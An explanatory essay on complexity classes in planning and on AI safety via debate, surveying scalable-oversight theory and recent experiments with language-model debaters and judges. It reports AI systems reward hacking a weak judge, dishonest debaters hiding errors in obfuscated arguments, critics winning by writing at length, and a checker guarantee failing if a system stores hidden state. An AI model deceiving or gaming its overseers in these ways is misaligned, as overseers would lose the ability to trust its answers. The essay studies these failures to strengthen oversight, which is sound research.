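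A player in a zero-sum game can treat the opponent's best reply as part of the objective function and then maximise as usual. But scoring a single move then requires solving the rest of the game, so the objective is no longer quick to compute. The argument that put maximisation in NP relied on a quick objective, so it doesn't apply here.

In the gate example, if the defender believes that the attacker will choose gate A with probability ¼, guarding either gate has an expected loss of 0.75, the same as the best worst-case guarantee. The worst-case policy is therefore also a best response to that belief. The commenter who compared decision theory with Bayesian statistics, and games with the frequentist search for guarantees, pointed to theorems by the statistician Abraham Wald about this connection. In a large game, finding such a belief can be as hard as solving the game.

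### Two modes of planning

Because NP-like and PSPACE-like problems call for different types of algorithm, Taylor infers that people may have two "cognitive modes", one for each. Someone without opponents can make long plans and do what seems likely to work, but someone facing an opponent can plan only up to the point where the opponent can interfere. Taylor concludes that the second planner needs a short OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and defensible plans, which can withstand possible attacks. She contrasts farming with border defence, and mechanical engineering with computer security.

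The small formula fits this description well. Setting *x*₁ to 1 is defensible because the player can still win after either reply. The player has to choose *x*₂ after the opponent moves, since a player who fixes every move in advance loses.

But waiting can be just as valuable when the next event is a coin flip, as in the earlier formula with a random variable. The reader who raised the special-case objection argued that a plan is harder to follow with a lot of randomness and no opponents than with a known state and an active opponent. Short reaction cycles are a response to uncertainty about what happens next, whether that uncertainty comes from an opponent or from chance.

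The complexity classes don't separate the two modes either, since a long game against random nature is PSPACE-complete. Farming has this structure if the farmer adapts to the weather each season, while the game of guarding two gates can be written as a table with four entries. Taylor described the correspondence only as rough, but these cases go against her own examples.

Her better argument comes from high-reliability engineering, which she places between the two modes. A bridge or an aircraft has to work across many conditions, and one could treat nature as an adversary that picks the condition. Taylor considers nature "qualitatively different from a true adversary", who searches for a way to break the design, whereas natural conditions arise haphazardly.

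Suppose a device fails on exactly one of 2³⁰ possible input patterns. Over a million uses with random inputs, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of ever failing. An attacker who finds the pattern can make it fail on the first try. An engineer may therefore reasonably accept a flaw that a security specialist may not. The distinction is sound, but it concerns how conditions are selected, not how many times the quantifiers alternate.

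When only a single design is chosen, the complexity also depends on whether the conditions are random or set by an attacker. If they are random and a small error is acceptable, a checker can test the design on a sample. Against an attacker, a sample may miss the one fatal pattern, so the question becomes whether some single design works on every input. Over a long series of moves, this difference disappears in the worst case, because planning against random nature is also a PSPACE problem, even when a small error is allowed.

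How people think is an empirical question, and the post offers no experiments. Li and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people reason about fixed policies rather than randomised ones. If so, people may not naturally use the methods that are optimal in many adversarial games, such as guarding gate A three-quarters of the time, which makes it risky to infer how they think from algorithms.

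One commenter suggested that if some part of the mind decides which mode to use, it might sometimes detect an opponent who isn't there. Psychologists could look for such errors, which could help to explain paranoia. Taylor wrote only that she suspected "there might actually be a discrete distinction". She has since applied complexity theory elsewhere, as in *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* (2024), but judging by their titles, none of her LessWrong posts from December 2023 to February 2025 is a sequel.

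### When interests are only partly opposed

Taylor's two cases leave out zero-sum games with more than two players and general-sum games, in which the players' interests are neither identical nor completely opposed. A player facing several others can prepare for the worst by treating them as a single opponent, which Demaine and colleagues describe as a "hive-mind" that colludes against the first player. The resulting guarantee holds whatever the others do, but it may be far too pessimistic if they are also competing with each other.

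A commenter suspected that general-sum games need their own cognitive mode. In the commenter's experience with AI systems that learn alongside one another, pure cooperation and pure competition were tractable, but the general case was not. The commenter thought this might be why people find it easier to assume that someone is either with them or against them.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone. Linear programming finds one quickly in a two-player zero-sum game with listed payoffs. For general-sum games, Roughgarden describes the same task as PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist but may be hard to find. Every such game has an equilibrium, but deciding whether any equilibrium gives both players at least a certain payoff is NP-hard.

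The gap also appears when a short program computes the payoffs. Slides from the University of Illinois put the search for a good enough reply to a known strategy in NP. They give EXP for deciding whether a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that gives one player at least a given payoff, and NEXP for deciding whether a general-sum game has one that gives both players at least that payoff. Predicting what two players will do is therefore easier when their interests are completely opposed than when they are only partly opposed and both players can gain from each other.

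## What the two classes say about checking an AI's answers

The commenter who doubted that maximising belongs in NP thought another use of the same classes did make sense. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), published in the same month as Taylor's post, proposed a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to assess directly. Two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

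Even a two-statement debate partly answers the commenter's objection that no witness proves a choice optimal. In a debate about the knapsack, one system names a selection and the other tries to name a better one. The judge only has to compare two totals, and the first system can be sure of winning only if it opens with the best selection.

Most questions need more than one reply. Irving and colleagues imagine asking two debaters, Alice and Bob, where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement may reverse the judge's opinion, so the debate has to continue until neither side can change it.

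### From direct answers to debate

To compare debate with simpler kinds of supervision, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*. The AI systems have unlimited computing power. For a question *q*, the judge's role determines which problems the systems can learn to answer correctly:

| What the judge does | Form of the question | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
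| Answers directly | *H*(*q*) | P |
| Checks one system's solution | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Hears a claim and one reply | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

The first row corresponds to supervised learning, in which a system imitates correct examples. The second corresponds to reinforcement learning, in which the system tries answers and gets a reward when the judge approves. Σ₂P is the second level of the polynomial-time hierarchy, and each further statement adds a level. The last row is the alternation theorem with the judge in place of Taylor's circuit.

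Taylor uses the classes to measure how hard the player's own problem is, and an opponent makes that problem harder. Irving and colleagues use them to measure how much a weak judge can learn from strong players, and in that setting an opponent makes the judge's problem easier. For example, working out whether light can win from a position on a large Reversi board is a PSPACE problem, but a judge can find the answer by watching two perfect players finish the game and then counting the pieces.

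Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argue that a weak judge need not limit a system's abilities.

### Counting primes by debate

Their main example is counting the prime numbers in a very large range. A judge can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but cannot test every number in the range. In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

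There are 11 primes from 0 to 31. Suppose Alice claims 12:

| Disputed range | True count | Alice's claim | Alice's split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–31 | 11 | 12 | 6 in 0–15, 6 in 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 5 | 6 | 3 in 16–23, 3 in 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 24–27, 2 in 28–31 |
| 24–27 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 24–25, 1 in 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 0 | 1 | 26 is not prime, 27 is |

The judge checks that 27 is 3 × 9, and Alice loses. Wherever she had put the extra prime, Bob could have picked a false half, like the challenger in the sliding-block game.

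For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debaters halve the range 100 times, and the judge does some addition and tests one number. The best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵.

The same procedure works for any count of items that a judge can check one at a time. For example, it would settle the courier's exact chance of getting through by splitting the flood patterns by whether the first road is open, then the second, and so on. The judge would need to look at only one pattern. But Bob has to know which half contains the error, so he must be able to do the counting himself.

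### Correct under optimal play

A judge who has watched such a debate has not verified the answer, because Alice can win with a false total if Bob picks a half that she counted correctly. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) says that a method of supervision "accesses" a class if a polynomial-time human can follow some strategy under which an optimal AI system answers every problem in the class correctly. Under this definition, the human has to trust that the system is optimal. If the transcript proved the answer by itself, it would be a witness, and the problem would be in NP.

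Hubinger uses this definition to rank several proposals. Ordinary debate accesses PSPACE. In a version with cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued. The copies are in the same position as the two teammates who had to name colours in separate rooms, and this version accesses NEXP. Some other proposals, in which people and AI systems exchange texts that contain pointers to further texts, access every problem that a computer can decide, however long it takes, so the ranking is a poor guide to what is practical.

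One commenter objected that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. If so, and if P does not contain PSPACE, no real system can play these debates optimally, so a proof about optimal play does not establish that real systems are safe. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) similarly think that an AI system that seems to solve NP-hard problems has probably learned something about the inputs that occur in practice and would be unlikely to solve the worst cases.

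Another commenter replied that trained systems will not be literally optimal, but it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. The commenter also rejected the assumption that a human judge can solve every problem in P, since no person can multiply a trillion numbers.

The reply defends the theorem well as a first test, because a method that fails even with perfect players is not worth building. But it doesn't show that slightly imperfect debaters will give only slightly worse answers. In the prime-counting debate, if Bob can test whether individual numbers are prime but can't count the primes, he can do little better than guess which half is wrong.

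### Flaws that neither debater can find

Human debaters ran into this difficulty when Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested debate on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that the number is composite with a test that does not find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of those two statements is false, but a debater who could always tell which one was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest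 debater says the same about the proof that the test works, and the judge has to choose between two arguments in which nobody has found a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But in the physics debates, they found no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. In their construction, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is false, then defends it with another such claim, and so on. If the chances are independent, ten claims are all true only once in 1,024 tries, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but even the debater who wrote it doesn't know where.

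This removes most of the advantage of debate over simple checking. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. They also argue that the problem arises in practice. An expert may rightly be 90% confident in an answer from long experience but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

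### Ruling out fragile arguments

One solution is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in advance, but that gives up the ability to settle a large dispute by examining a small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) keeps that ability by changing the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of choosing one to attack. Alice must then pick a probability that she says is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

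In the RSA-2048 example, suppose neither debater has any idea whether a factor lies below X. Bob can assign a probability of ½ to each of Alice's two statements. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these probabilities is too low, but she knows no more about the factors than he does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

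But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but at 99% per step it is only 37% likely. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its steps. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is correct, so the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, though not to be safe.

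The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one claim is true given others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

The three of them and Brown-Cohen have since replaced the estimator with a simpler procedure. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which of her smaller claims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the claims to examine further.

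Suppose the judge would accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do, but at most half do. She must then have misdescribed at least ⅔ − ½ = ⅙ of the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her list of supporting papers, his chance of finding a false entry is at least ⅙ ÷ ⅔ = ¼. After ten independent picks, it is at least about 94%. If Alice had claimed that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false entry would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject such an argument as too fragile.

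The papers may depend on further claims. If Bob's chance of following the error is at least 1/ρ at each of *d* levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, he needs roughly a thousand attempts, whereas a full search with 99 claims at each branch would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average as in the earlier protocol.

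Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on asking human judges questions, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* questions to find the flaw. Improving on this would require an assumption about how human judgements are related to each other. With realistic debaters, debate therefore falls well short of PSPACE, but the result shows which arguments they can settle.

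### The judge's time and the need for an opponent

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read an impractically long transcript. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge needs to read only O(log *n*) bits of a debate, where *n* is the size of the question. Alice writes out every step the judge would have done, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check its output against its two inputs. This makes judging much less work, but the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't address errors that Bob cannot find.

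The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful prover, without an opponent, can convince a randomised polynomial-time checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But its proof needs a complete mathematical description of the computation, which isn't available when some steps consist of asking a person. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, recover a similar guarantee for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the person's answers are wrong. The checker can then test a random sample of those answers. They give a second method for cases where the answers follow a simple algebraic formula.

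In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the method for error-tolerant computations more efficient. They restore the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In their test, the checker consulted an image classifier a median of about 76 times, compared with up to 67 million times for the full computation. The guarantee fails if the system can store information where the checker does not reset it.

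All of these theorems assume that the systems know what the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. In one case they construct, opposing debaters can answer wrongly in half of all rounds, but cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. For any *d*, there are also problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. On these problems, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly.

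The comparison with cooperation is a less serious problem for debate than the sensitivity to wrong verdicts. The cooperating debaters both aim to find the correct answer, and supervisors want debate because they cannot assume that an AI system has this aim. Human judges, however, will certainly give some wrong verdicts.

### Experiments with language models

Irving and colleagues first ran a test close to the theory. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two programs argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the judge chose the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time. Both programs searched for their best moves with full access to the judge, which is much easier with six pixels than with an argument in English.

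With language models, the result depends much more on which model criticises which. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's statements without checking them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so in terms of the complexity classes, one claim and one reply did as well as a longer alternation.

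Results differ when debate is used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, an extra round of rebuttal compensated, so longer debates may matter more in training than in a single test. The critics also needed a word limit, because without one they learned to win by writing at length.

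*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the most recent controlled experiment, compared people and language models as judges of debates. It covered ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life, with ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of them began with a false belief about the subject. The human experiments divided 507 participants among debate, several kinds of group discussion, and a comparison in which a single AI adviser argued for one statement.

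| Judge | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started about ten points below the adviser group. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The debaters received instructions but no training in debate, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they played close to optimally.

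Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.
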